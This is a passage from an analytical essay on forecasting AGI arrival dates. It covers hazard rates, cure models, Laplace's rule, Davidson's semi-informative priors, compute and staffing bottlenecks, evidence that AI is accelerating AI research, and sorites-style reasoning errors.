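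A constant hazard also means that the expected wait doesn't shrink as time passes. If fifty years pass without AGI and the hazard is still 1%, the median arrival date is still 69 years away. This would fit poorly with a project that makes visible progress, so forecasters who use a constant hazard usually mean it as a starting point.

Any constant hazard above zero makes eventual arrival certain. With a hazard of one in 100,000 a year, the median arrival is about 69,000 years away, but the cumulative hazard H(t) still grows without limit, so the probability that AGI never arrives is zero. A modeller who chooses a constant positive hazard has therefore assumed that AGI will eventually arrive. The model's 100% probability of arrival is not evidence for that claim, because every positive value of h gives the same result.

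The assumption is stronger than it looks, because it requires people to be still working on AI in every future century. Suppose that civilisation also faces a constant hazard, e, of ending from causes other than AI. The chance that AGI comes first is then its share of the combined hazard:

P(AGI ever arrives) = h / (h + e)

Leslie's estimate of a 30% risk of extinction over five centuries corresponds to a rate of about 0.07% a year. If that rate applied to causes other than AI and stayed constant, AGI would have a 99% chance of arriving before extinction with a yearly hazard of 5%, but only an 88% chance with a yearly hazard of 0.5%.

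### Falling hazards

If the hazard falls over time, whether arrival is certain depends on how fast it falls. Two formulas show the difference. In both, t is the number of years from now and c is the hazard at the start.

With h(t) = c/(1+t), the summed hazard is c × ln(1+t). This sum grows ever more slowly but without limit, so eventual arrival is certain. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from a run of failures, gives a hazard of roughly this form.

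With h(t) = c/(1+t)², the summed hazard is c × t/(1+t), which never exceeds c. The never-share is therefore exp(−c).

Suppose c is 0.1, so both hazards begin at 10% a year. Under c/(1+t), the chance of arrival is 21% within ten years and 37% within a century. It reaches 50% after 1,023 years and 90% after ten billion. Under c/(1+t)², the chance is 9% within ten years and never reaches 10%, which leaves about a 90% chance that AGI never arrives. The slower-falling hazard, c/(1+t), makes eventual arrival mathematically certain, but someone who accepted that hazard would have almost no reason to prepare for AGI in any particular century after the first.

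Dwarkesh Patel gave a practical reason to expect a falling hazard in a 2025 essay for his podcast. He wrote of AGI that "it's either this decade or bust", and explained that by "bust" he meant only a lower probability per year. He argued that AI had progressed mainly because the computing power used to train the leading systems had grown more than fourfold each year. He said this growth can't continue past 2030, because chips, electricity and even the share of the world's output that training could absorb will run short. After that, progress will have to come mostly from better algorithms, and researchers will already have found the easier improvements. He still gave a 50% chance that AI would learn on the job as well as a person does by 2032, which is after the decade in question.

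"Probability per year" can mean either the hazard or the density. The density is the chance, as seen from today, that AGI arrives in a particular year. It falls even when the hazard is constant, because AGI can't arrive in 2045 if it has already arrived. With a constant hazard of 5%, the chance of arrival is 4.9% in the first year and 1.8% in the twenty-first. A forecaster who reports declining yearly probabilities may therefore expect AI progress to continue as before. Patel, however, expects the hazard itself to fall, because he argues that progress will slow down.

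Patel also described his timeline as lognormal, a standard distribution with a long tail of late dates. A lognormal distribution puts all of its probability on finite dates. Taken literally, Patel's forecast therefore implies that advanced AI is certain to arrive eventually, even though the hazard rate falls very low.

Published percentiles often imply a hazard that first rises and then falls. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), Eli Lifland gave a 10% date of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90% date of 2085 for an "automated coder", AI that could replace all the programmers at a company building AGI. These dates imply an average hazard of about 7% a year from the end of 2025 to mid-2027, 12% for the next five years and 3% from then until 2085. They do not determine the chance that automated coders never arrive, which would be zero if the hazard stayed at 3%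 after 2085 and 10% if it dropped to zero.

A forecaster's hazard can also fall because the forecaster is learning. Suppose someone thinks the hazard is constant but is unsure of its value, giving equal chances to 5% and 0.5%. Their overall hazard today is the average, 2.75%. If twenty years pass without AGI, the lower value becomes much more likely, and the overall hazard falls to 1.8%. After fifty years it is 0.9%, even though nothing has made AGI harder to build. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) applies this classical result to whether AI agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Zhao shows that a hazard that falls across many tasks is compatible with a constant hazard within each of them.

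So a forecaster's hazard can fall even if they expect no slowdown in progress and have no doubt about the eventual claim. Any mixture of constant hazards above zero makes arrival certain. For there to be a chance that advanced AI never arrives, the mixture must include some probability that the hazard is zero.

### Adding a share for "never"

The simplest model of that kind has two parameters. The never-share is π, and h is the hazard in the cases where AGI does eventually arrive:

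F(t) = (1 − π)(1 − exp(−ht))

Medical statisticians call this a mixture cure model. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) dates cure models to the 1940s and reports that they are now used in cancer research, credit scoring and engineering. In a leukaemia study, for example, the model treats a share of patients as cured and applies the hazard of relapse only to the rest. For AGI, the never-share corresponds to the share of cured patients.

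The two parameters separate the eventual claim from the timing claim. The eventual claim depends only on π, and once π is fixed, h determines the dates. Take a never-share of 10% with hazards of 5% and 0.5%:

| | h = 5% | h = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| AGI within 10 years | 35% | 4% |
| AGI at any time | 90% | 90% |
| Never-share after 10 years without AGI | 15% | 10% |
| Never-share after 20 years without AGI | 23% | 11% |
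| Never-share after 50 years without AGI | 58% | 12% |

The last three rows come from Bayes's theorem, which can be illustrated with a hundred possible worlds. AGI never arrives in ten of them and eventually arrives in the other ninety. With a hazard of 5%, AGI has not yet arrived after twenty years in about 33 of those ninety. Adding the ten where it never arrives gives 43 worlds without AGI, so the never-share is now 10/43, or 23%. With a hazard of 0.5%, AGI has still not arrived in 81 of the ninety, and the never-share has risen only to 10/91, or 11%.

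People with short timelines should therefore lose more confidence in the eventual claim as years pass without AGI. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2040, and they have learned nothing else, Ruth's never-share should rise from 5% to 21%, while Olav's should still be about 5%. If it still has not arrived by the end of 2060, Ruth's should be 42% and Olav's 6%. Ruth's rises more, even though she began as the greater optimist about AI, because Olav never expected AGI by 2060 and so learns very little from its absence.

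Ruth could reply that she would sooner doubt her dates than the claim that AGI will eventually arrive. This is reasonable, and a forecaster can allow for it in advance. Suppose someone gives 45% to a yearly hazard of 5%, 45% to a hazard of 0.5% and 10% to "never". After twenty years without AGI, the probability of the lower hazard rises to 61%, and that of "never" only to 15%. Most of the confidence lost in the 5% hazard has moved to later dates. If the forecaster had instead given the full 90% to the 5% hazard, "never" would have risen to 23%. The reply therefore works only for people who took the slower hazard seriously from the start, and only for a time, because eventually even that hazard should have produced AGI.

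Ruth would also have evidence besides non-arrival. If AI systems had kept improving through the 2030s but fallen short of some definition of AGI, she would have good reason to think that AGI was late, not impossible. If progress had stopped for fifteen years while researchers tried everything they could think of, she should probably raise her never-share by more than the formula does.

In the cure model, the overall hazard falls over time even though h is constant. With a never-share of 10% and h at 5%, the overall hazard is 4.5% at first and 3.8% after twenty years without AGI, because by then it is more likely that AGI will never arrive. Rodríguez notes that the hazard among those who will eventually experience an event is always higher than the hazard for everyone, and warns that people must specify which of the two they mean. A forecaster who says "5% a year, if it is possible at all"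 is giving AGI less than a 5% chance of arriving next year.

There can be a never-share even if research never ends. Benkert and Letina (2024), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, model a researcher who chooses in each period which of several projects to invest in, when at most one of them can lead to the innovation. They show that once the search has begun, the best policy is to continue until it succeeds, yet there is a positive probability that it never does. In terms of hazards, the search can last forever, but its summed hazard is finite. The model is not about AI, but it shows that continued research is not enough to guarantee that AGI will arrive without some assumption about how the chance of success changes as research goes on.

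### The letter in the desk

In the cure model, a long wait lowers both the chance that AGI will ever arrive and the chance that it will arrive next year. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) shows with a simple puzzle that the two chances can also move in opposite directions.

Someone is looking for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in their desk. The desk has eight drawers, and the letter is equally likely to be in any of them. They open the drawers one at a time. After each empty drawer, what happens to the chance that the letter is in the desk, and to the chance that it is in the next drawer?

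The easiest way to solve the puzzle is to imagine ten equally likely places, the eight drawers and two places somewhere else. At the start, the next drawer has a 1 in 10 chance of holding the letter. After one empty drawer, nine places are left and the chance is 1 in 9. After four it is 1 in 6, and after seven it is 1 in 3. Meanwhile the desk as a whole becomes less likely, because the eliminated places were all in the desk. Its chance falls from 8/10 to 7/9, then 4/6, then 1/3. In general, if L is the initial chance that the letter is in the desk, n the number of drawers and i the number found empty, then

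P(next drawer) = L / (n − iL)

P(in the desk) = L(n − i) / (n − iL)

The result depends on the searcher never opening the same drawer twice. Falk and colleagues also consider an absent-minded professor who instantly forgets which drawers she has searched. If the letter is in the desk, she has a one in eight chance of picking the right drawer each time. This is a cure model with a constant hazard. After each failed search, the chance that the letter is in the desk falls, and so does the chance that she will find it in the next drawer she opens.

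| Failed attempts | In the desk (careful) | Next drawer (careful) | In the desk (forgetful) | Next drawer (forgetful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% | 78% | 9.7% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% | 70% | 8.8% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% | 61% | 7.6% |

Whether AI research is more like the careful search or the forgetful one is partly an empirical question. If there were eight promising approaches to AGI, and each took a decade to test, then each failure should make us less sure that AGI will ever arrive, but we should also think it more likely to arrive in the coming decade than it was in the last one. If success instead depends on a lucky discovery that is no closer after a failure, both probabilities should fall.

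The careful search also differs from AI research in that the number of drawers is known. Falk and colleagues mention a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes is certain that one of six plaster busts of Napoleon contains a pearl. As he smashes them, the chance that the next one contains it rises from 1 in 6 to certainty. Holmes can work out this chance because he knows how many busts are left. Someone who is just as certain that AGI will arrive, but doesn't know how many approaches remain, can't work out the chance that the next one will succeed, because it could be the second of six or the second of six hundred.

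People find these problems difficult. Falk and colleagues gave 61 students questions about the desk and an equivalent problem about waiting for a late-night bus. Thirty-five students gave a falling chance for the whole search and 27 gave a rising chance for the next step, but only 12 did both. None of them worked out a correct set of numbers.

The most common mistake, made in about two thirds of the answers, was to hold one probability fixed. Some students assumed that the desk always had an 80% chance of containing the letter, however many drawers were empty, while others assumed that each drawer always had a 10% chance. Falk and colleagues suspect that the students thought of the 80% as a property of the desk, like its colour, rather than a measure of what the searcher knew. Forecasters could make both mistakes about AGI. For example, someone who gives the eventual claim a 95% chance in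 every decade, whatever has happened in the meantime, is treating the 95% as a fixed property of the technology.

Making all the possibilities visible helped. When Falk and colleagues changed the puzzle to a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, 18 out of 54 students in a new group solved it. But none of the 54 then solved the original bus problem, although the same reasoning would have worked. In that problem, there is a 60% chance the bus is still running, and if it is, it will come before midnight. Many students could not see the other 40% as further places to look. "Never" is similarly hard to picture on a timeline, which may be one reason forecasters leave it out.

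### Why waiting does not reveal the never-share

Estimating π from experience is like estimating the proportion of patients that a treatment cures, which doctors can do only after following patients for long enough. *A two-sample comparison of mean survival times of uncured sub-populations* (2023) states formally that if a study ends before all the uncured patients could have had the event, an event that comes later is indistinguishable from one that never comes.

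In one hypothetical disease, nobody is cured and every patient faces a 1% yearly hazard of relapse. In another, half of the patients are cured and the rest face a 2% yearly hazard. After ten years, 9.5% of patients with the first disease and 9.1% of those with the second have relapsed. In a study of 1,000 people with each disease, that is about 95 relapses against 91, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. After a century the figures would be 63% and 43%, and eventually they would reach 100% and 50%. A ten-year study would therefore support both models almost equally well, even though only the first makes relapse certain for every patient.

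A larger study would distinguish these two models, but only because both assume constant hazards. Without some such assumption, no number of patients would be enough, because two hazards can be identical until the study ends and differ afterwards. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues explain that many standard cure models have a unique solution in principle, but the available data may not be enough to find it.

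They illustrate this with a leukaemia trial that followed patients for up to 7.3 years. The curve showing the proportion of patients without a relapse, treatment failure or death flattens towards the end, with no new events for more than a year, which suggests that many of the remaining patients are cured. When they cut the same data off after one year, the curve is still falling. They also cite an analysis by Othus and colleagues of six cancer trials, each at an earlier and a later date. Cure models fitted to the earlier data sometimes gave considerably different estimates of average survival from those fitted to the later data, and nobody could have predicted in which direction.

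Statisticians have tests for whether a study has lasted long enough. One, by Selukar and Othus, takes the estimated chance that an uncured patient reaches the end of the study without an event, and divides it by the same chance for all patients. They recommend accepting the follow-up as sufficient when this ratio is below 0.05. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) points out that the test does not estimate how long a study would need to be, but solving the model for time gives that length. With a never-share of 10%, a study would need about 105 years of follow-up for a hazard of 5%, and about 1,050 years for a hazard of 0.5%.

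The problem is worse for AGI because a medical study has hundreds of patients, while AI research has only one history. Doctors can recognise a cure fraction because the curve for a whole group flattens out while some of its members remain well. A single patient who has not relapsed has no such curve, and neither does a technology that has not arrived. If AGI is built, everyone will learn that the never-share was below 100%, but not whether it should have been 1% or 40%. Until then, a forecaster has to estimate π from arguments about what people can build and what might permanently stop them, and a longer record of waiting will be a poor substitute for those arguments.

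## How forecasters estimate the hazard rate

Nobody can measure the hazard rate of AGI directly, so forecasters infer it from other evidence. The simplest evidence is that people have tried to build AGI for decades and have not succeeded.

### Sixty-four years without AGI

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that a sunrise has the same unknown chance p each day, and that before any observations every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After N sunrises and no failures, the chance of another is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is the proportion of successes in the record after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

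Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, applied this rule to AGI in 2021. He counted each calendar year as a trial, beginning in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. By 2020 there had been 64 trials and 64 failures, so the chance of success in the next trial was 1/66, or 1.5%. Every further failure lowers that chance a little. The chance of reaching 2036 without AGI is therefore

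65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

which leaves 16/81, or about 20%, for AGI by 2036.

The calculation requires a starting date but no assumptions about neural networks or the brain. If serious attempts began in 2000, there were 20 failures by 2020, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 43%. If they began with the industrial revolution in 1800, the chance is 7%.

A worse problem is that someone using Laplace's rule in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance of arriving within ten. Anyone who knows how ambitious research projects usually go would reject both figures. The rule's estimate for 2036 is also too optimistic, because the only reason it allows for doubting that AGI will arrive next year is that AGI didn't arrive in earlier years. Davidson points out that there was another reason for doubt before research began, which is that ambitious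 projects usually take a long time.

### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson kept Laplace's method but let the forecaster choose four inputs that the simple calculation had fixed. The first two are the starting date and what counts as a trial. The third is the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first trial, which Laplace's rule sets at 50%. The fourth is the number of "virtual successes", or imaginary successes added to the record. This number controls how quickly failures reduce the estimate.

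Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) illustrates the last input with someone who starts with a yearly chance of 1/100. After 100 failures, the chance falls to 1/200 with one virtual success but only to 1/110 with ten, because the larger imaginary record outweighs the real one. Davidson mostly used one virtual success and found that other reasonable values changed his results little.

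The first-trial probability matters far more. He estimated it from how long people had taken to achieve other difficult things, including technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build, technologies that transformed work and society, and proofs of notable mathematical conjectures. For a trial of one calendar year, he favoured a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 and thought anything above 1/50 or below 1/3000 would be hard to justify.

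Take a first-trial probability of 1/300. With one virtual success, this is like starting with one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures. After n real failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(300 + n), and the probability of getting through n years without AGI is

S(n) = 299/300 × 300/301 × … × (298 + n)/(299 + n) = 299/(299 + n)

This gives an 82% chance that AGI would not have arrived by 2020. Since it had not, the chance that it arrives by 2036 is 1 − 363/379, or about 4%.

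Under Laplace's rule, 64 failures cut the yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/66, but here they cut it only from 1/300 to 1/364. Someone who expected AGI to take centuries should hardly be surprised that it didn't come in the first 64 years, so Davidson concludes that the failure so far is not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. By the same reasoning, almost all of the difference between 20% and 4% comes from what the forecaster believed before the first trial, rather than from the record of failure.

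Research doesn't come in separate attempts, so it is also unclear what counts as a "first trial" of building AGI. Davidson shows that the results of Laplace's rule depend on the length chosen for a trial. The chance of AGI in the first decade would have been 91% with one-year trials, 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. He instead starts with a judgement about a longer period and derives the first-trial probability from it. If a forecaster thinks that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving in the first 20 years, the first-trial probability is 1/181 for yearly trials and 1/2161 for monthly ones, and both give a 6.2% chance of AGI by 2036.

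This reply deals with the length of a trial, but forecasters can still disagree about when the trials began. That disagreement matters less when the first-trial probability is low. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, starting in 1800 gives a 3% chance of advanced AI by 2036, and starting in 2000 gives 5%. Laplace's rule gives 7% and 43% for the same start dates.

Another objection is that the chance of success can't have been the same in 1957 as in 2020, because AGI probably requires several advances that build on one another. Davidson tested models in which researchers must complete a series of steps. In these models, the yearly chance of success is very low at first, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. After a few decades, though, their estimates were within a factor of two of those from his simpler model, because the multi-step models contain no information about how many steps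 remain.

### Certain eventually, unlikely soon

As n grows, 299/(299 + n) approaches zero, so in this model AGI is certain to arrive eventually. This certainty comes from the assumption that p, though unknown, is not exactly zero. Given that AGI had not arrived by 2020, the median arrival date is 2383, and the probability of arrival doesn't reach 90% until the fifty-third century.

Davidson gave an initial weight of 10% or 20% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. If the first-trial probability is 1/300, a weight of 10% in 1956 grows to only 12% by 2020, and including this weight lowers the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.7%.

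Assigning the same 10% probability to AGI being impossible changes the forecast from Laplace's rule much more. Under that rule, if AGI were possible, it would have had a 98% chance of arriving by 2020. Because it had not arrived by then, the probability that it is impossible rises from 10% to 88%. The chance of AGI by 2036 falls to about 2%, from the 20% the rule gives when AGI is assumed to be possible.

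For his overall estimates, Davidson also used trials defined by effort instead of time. In one version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. In another, it is a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. Both inputs were growing fast, so many of these trials would take place before 2036. His central assumptions gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computing power. He then combined the versions, giving each an initial weight and adjusting the weights because AGI had not yet arrived.

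| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability for a calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on research starting in 2000, not 1956 | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on "impossible" | 20% | 10% | 10% |
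| **AGI by 2036** | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| **AGI by 2100** | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The central column leaves an 80% chance that AGI arrives after 2100 or never. The initial weight on "impossible" is only 10%, so most of that 80% is on arrival after 2100. Davidson says he set the weights by intuition, and he encourages readers to try their own.

He meant these numbers as a starting point that forecasters should update with other evidence. The method leaves out how capable AI systems are and how fast they are improving. In 2021, he thought this made its near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Now the omission makes them too low. Adding six more years of failure to the version with a first-trial probability of 1/300 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 2.6%, even though during those years AI began to solve mathematical problems that had been open for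 decades. To use that kind of evidence, a forecaster needs a hazard rate that depends on more than elapsed time.

### If growth in computing power slows

In Davidson's computing-power trials, the yearly hazard depends on how many times computing power doubles in a year. He counted percentage increases rather than fixed amounts because he was unsure of even the order of magnitude of the effort that AGI would take. If AGI could require ten times today's computing power or ten thousand times, each doubling might be the one that is enough.

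Suppose each doubling of computing power has a 5% chance of being enough for AGI. While computing power grows fourfold each year, it doubles twice a year, and the yearly chance of AGI is nearly 10%. If growth slows to 50% a year, computing power completes only slightly more than half a doubling each year, and the yearly chance falls to about 3%. It falls because researchers are covering the unexplored range more slowly, not because AGI has become harder to build.

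This is one way to make sense of Dwarkesh Patel's argument that the chance of AGI per year will fall after 2030, when computing power can no longer grow at its present rate. In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he also said he didn't expect AGI in the next few years, because current systems don't learn on the job as an employee does and he saw no obvious way to add this ability. But he noted that GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier, so another seven years might be enough to find a way. If AI misses the dates he gave, he thinks the world could look relatively normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

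Benjamin Todd makes a more detailed version of the argument in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he updated in October 2026. He expects AI progress either to produce AGI by around 2030 or to slow significantly, and he puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%.

His case for a slowdown begins with chips. AI companies have bought many more chips each year partly by taking a larger share of the most advanced production, but that share is already around half. Once it doubles again, they will have to wait for new factories. Those factories need lithography machines from a single company, ASML, which might support only 20% annual growth in world chip production from 2029. If chips also become 30% more efficient each year, the computing power available for AI would grow by about 50% a year, compared with three- to fivefold recently. Electricity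 may also run short, since AI chips could use 4% of American electricity by 2028, and a further tenfold expansion would take that to 40%.

Research staff may be another limit. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and no company can repeat that tenfold growth many times without running out of qualified people. As discoveries get harder to make, steady progress requires an ever larger workforce. If growth in both computing power and staff slowed sharply, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven.

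The article also considers how money might loosen these limits. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times as much for it. The chipmaker TSMC spent only $150 billion on equipment and factories over five years, and could spend far more if AI were earning trillions. The slowdown is therefore less certain than it would be if the limits were physical, and may depend on whether AI earns enough before 2030 to pay for the next expansion.

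Slower growth also does not necessarily mean a lower hazard. Even with slower growth, the world would have far more chips and researchers in 2035 than in 2026, so the hazard could keep rising if success depended mainly on how many experiments people run each year. It falls only if each advance needs proportionately more effort than the last, as it does when every doubling of effort has the same chance of being enough. The rising cost of discoveries is some evidence for this, but nobody knows how closely the chance of AGI follows that pattern.

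80,000 Hours gives rough probabilities of 40% for a fast scenario, in which AI has transformative effects within the next few years, 30% for a medium scenario, in which this happens later but before 2036, and 30% for everything else, assuming no major pause. If the fast scenario runs to the end of 2029, these figures imply an average hazard of about 16% a year until then and 12% a year from 2030 to 2035. This decline is much smaller than one might expect from the argument about bottlenecks. If the fast scenario ends a year earlier, the hazard falls from 23% to 10%. The article warns that the probabilities can move by 25 points from one day to the next, so they are too unstable to show how steep the decline should be.

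Suppose, for example, that the hazard rate declines steeply, with AGI having a 15% chance of arriving each year from 2027 through 2030 and a 2% chance each year after that. It then has a 48% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, but only a 54% chance by the end of 2036. The median date is early 2033. If 2030 ends without AGI, the median moves to 2065.

A person with this forecast should therefore change their plans substantially if AGI hasn't arrived by 2031, even if nothing else has surprised them. Their probability that AGI never arrives is zero if the 2% hazard rate continues forever, but it would be 52% if the rate fell to zero after 2030.

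### If AI speeds up AI research

In his forecast, Patel assumed that better algorithms would become harder to find after 2030. One of the people who wrote *AI 2027* replied in a comment on his essay that AI will be doing much of the searching by then. Once AI can replace programmers, this commenter argued, algorithms will improve faster, and then faster still as AI takes over the rest of the research. Advances expected in 2032 could come in 2028. In that case, the hazard rate would rise when Patel expects it to fall.

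The most detailed evidence of such an effect comes from Anthropic, a leading AI company. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. As Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

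The estimate that the pace has doubled comes from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. A speedup of 1.1 times would make little difference to most timelines. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

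If the estimate is right, AI must be making researchers much more than twice as productive. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Progress comes from both larger training runs and better software. If the two used to contribute equally and training runs are still growing at their old rate, software must improve three times as fast for total progress to double.

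Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the computing power for experiments doesn't grow to match, software progress rises only with the square root of labour. Tripling the speed of progress then takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates four to nine times, then raises this to around ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

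Cotra thinks that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a similar conclusion about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors, but adds that the estimates could be wrong, a bottleneck could appear or the companies could stop. One year of faster progress is evidence that the hazard rate has risen, but the extrapolation to superintelligence holds only if the speed-up itself keeps growing.

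One reason it might not is that some of the acceleration may come from chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, so doubling both inputs doubles progress, but doubling labour alone increases it by only 46%. After allowing for likely growth in research computing power, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

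This disagreement affects what to expect after 2030. If most of the acceleration comes from extra computing power, the shortages that Patel and Todd describe would limit it too. If it comes from AI doing more of the thinking, progress could keep accelerating for longer, although that AI also needs chips to run on.

Google's evidence is less clear. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. A month later, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement had been a major factor in the quality and release speed of its recent models (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026).

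Both statements could be true, because if discoveries are getting harder, AI might do a large share of the research and still only keep progress at its old rate. Reports that AI writes code or designs experiments are therefore weak evidence of a rising hazard rate unless they also show that capabilities are improving faster. METR's assessment of Anthropic includes a measurement of this, so it is more informative than a list of automated tasks, but it covers only one company.

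The invented forecast shows how much the chance of AGI depends on whether AI takes over the research. In every row below, AGI has a 15% chance of arriving each year through 2030, and the rows differ only in the hazard rate after that.

| Yearly chance after 2030 | AGI by the end of 2030 | AGI by the end of 2036 | Median further wait if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, because growth in inputs slows | 48% | 54% | 34 years |
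| 15%, as before | 48% | 80% | 4 years |
| 30%, because AI speeds up research | 48% | 94% | 2 years |

People who hold these three views would agree on every forecast up to 2030, but if AGI hasn't arrived by then, one of them should expect to wait decades and another about two years.

### How fast, and how far?

Faster progress brings AGI closer, but predicting when it will arrive also requires an estimate of how much progress is still needed. Davidson avoided making that estimate by comparing AGI with other difficult projects, so his method couldn't use evidence about current systems. Anyone who does use that evidence has to say what level of performance would amount to AGI.

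One common measure is the length of tasks that AI can complete, based on how long they take human experts. 80,000 Hours reports that in September 2026 the best models could complete three-hour tasks in coding, AI research and cybersecurity with 80% reliability, and that this length was doubling every four months. At that rate, AI would be able to complete tasks that take a month of working time in about two years. Reaching ten-year tasks, which some might require for AGI, would take seven more doublings, or another 28 months. If the trend continues, even a large disagreement about the required task length makes little difference to the forecast date.

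A sceptic can accept this trend and still expect AGI much later, by denying that it measures the right thing. Many jobs involve deciding what to do, coordinating with people and working without a clear test of success. If coding is half of a programmer's work and AI makes it ten times as fast, the programmer becomes only about twice as productive. On this view, AI could complete very long coding tasks and still be an unknown distance from doing the rest of the work. The article replies that AI is improving quickly at messier tasks too, though from a lower starting point. That reply supports a premise about the rate of progress, but how far AI still has to go remains a matter of judgement.

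Distance and rate also affect each other. Suppose two people agree that progress is now twice as fast as before, but one thinks AGI requires ten years of progress at the old pace and the other thinks it requires forty.

| Future pace of progress | Ten years' worth remaining | Forty years' worth remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at twice the old pace | 5 years | 20 years |
| Doubles every year, from 2 times to 4, 8 and so on | 2.5 years | 4.3 years |
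| Falls by 10% every year, starting at twice the old pace | 6.6 years | never |

If the pace of progress keeps doubling, a fourfold disagreement about the distance to AGI changes the arrival date by less than two years, so someone confident of rapid compounding can defend a short timeline without knowing the distance very well. At a steady pace, the same disagreement changes the date by fifteen years. If the pace keeps falling by 10% a year, all future progress adds up to only twenty years of progress at the old rate. The person with the shorter distance estimate should then expect AGI in 2033, and the person with the longer one should expect it never to arrive.

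## Arguments that slide from "eventually" to "soon"

Predicting a date for AGI requires estimating how fast AI is progressing and how far it still has to go. Some arguments omit both estimates and go straight from "AGI will arrive eventually" to "AGI will arrive soon". Numbering the premises makes this slide easier to notice than it is in ordinary prose.

### One year at a time

The simplest slide has the form of the sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle about heaps. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and one extra grain never turns something that isn't a heap into a heap. So two grains don't make a heap, three don't, and in the end a million don't either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) explains that the puzzle arises with words such as "heap" and "bald", which have no clear boundary, so a tiny difference never seems enough to matter. "Nearly certain"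 has no clear boundary either:

1. It is nearly certain that AGI will have arrived by the end of 2526.
2. One year never makes the difference between "nearly certain" and "not nearly certain".
3. So it is nearly certain that AGI will have arrived by the end of 2036.

Suppose the hazard is a constant 1% a year, starting at the end of 2026. The probabilities are then:

| AGI by the end of | Probability | Lost by going back one more year |
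|---|---|---|
| 2526 | 99.3% | 0.007 points |
| 2326 | 95.0% | 0.05 points |
| 2126 | 63% | 0.4 points |
| 2037 | 10.4% | 0.9 points |
| 2036 | 9.5% | 0.9 points |

Each step lowers the probability by less than one percentage point, but the 490 steps from 2526 to 2036 lower it by almost 90 points. If "nearly certain" means at least 95%, premise 2 is false only for the step from the end of 2326 to the end of 2325, where the probability falls from 95.02% to 94.97%. Someone who leaves the phrase vague can't say which step fails, but can still see that 99.3% is nearly certain and 9.5% is not.

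The same mistake is possible without any vague words. Suppose an argument has the premise that AGI will arrive by the end of 2526, and 490 more premises that each rule out one year, from 2526 back to 2037. It follows that AGI will arrive by the end of 2036. The argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if all the premises are. At a 1% annual hazard, each of the 491 premises has a probability above 99%, but the conclusion has a probability of 9.5%.

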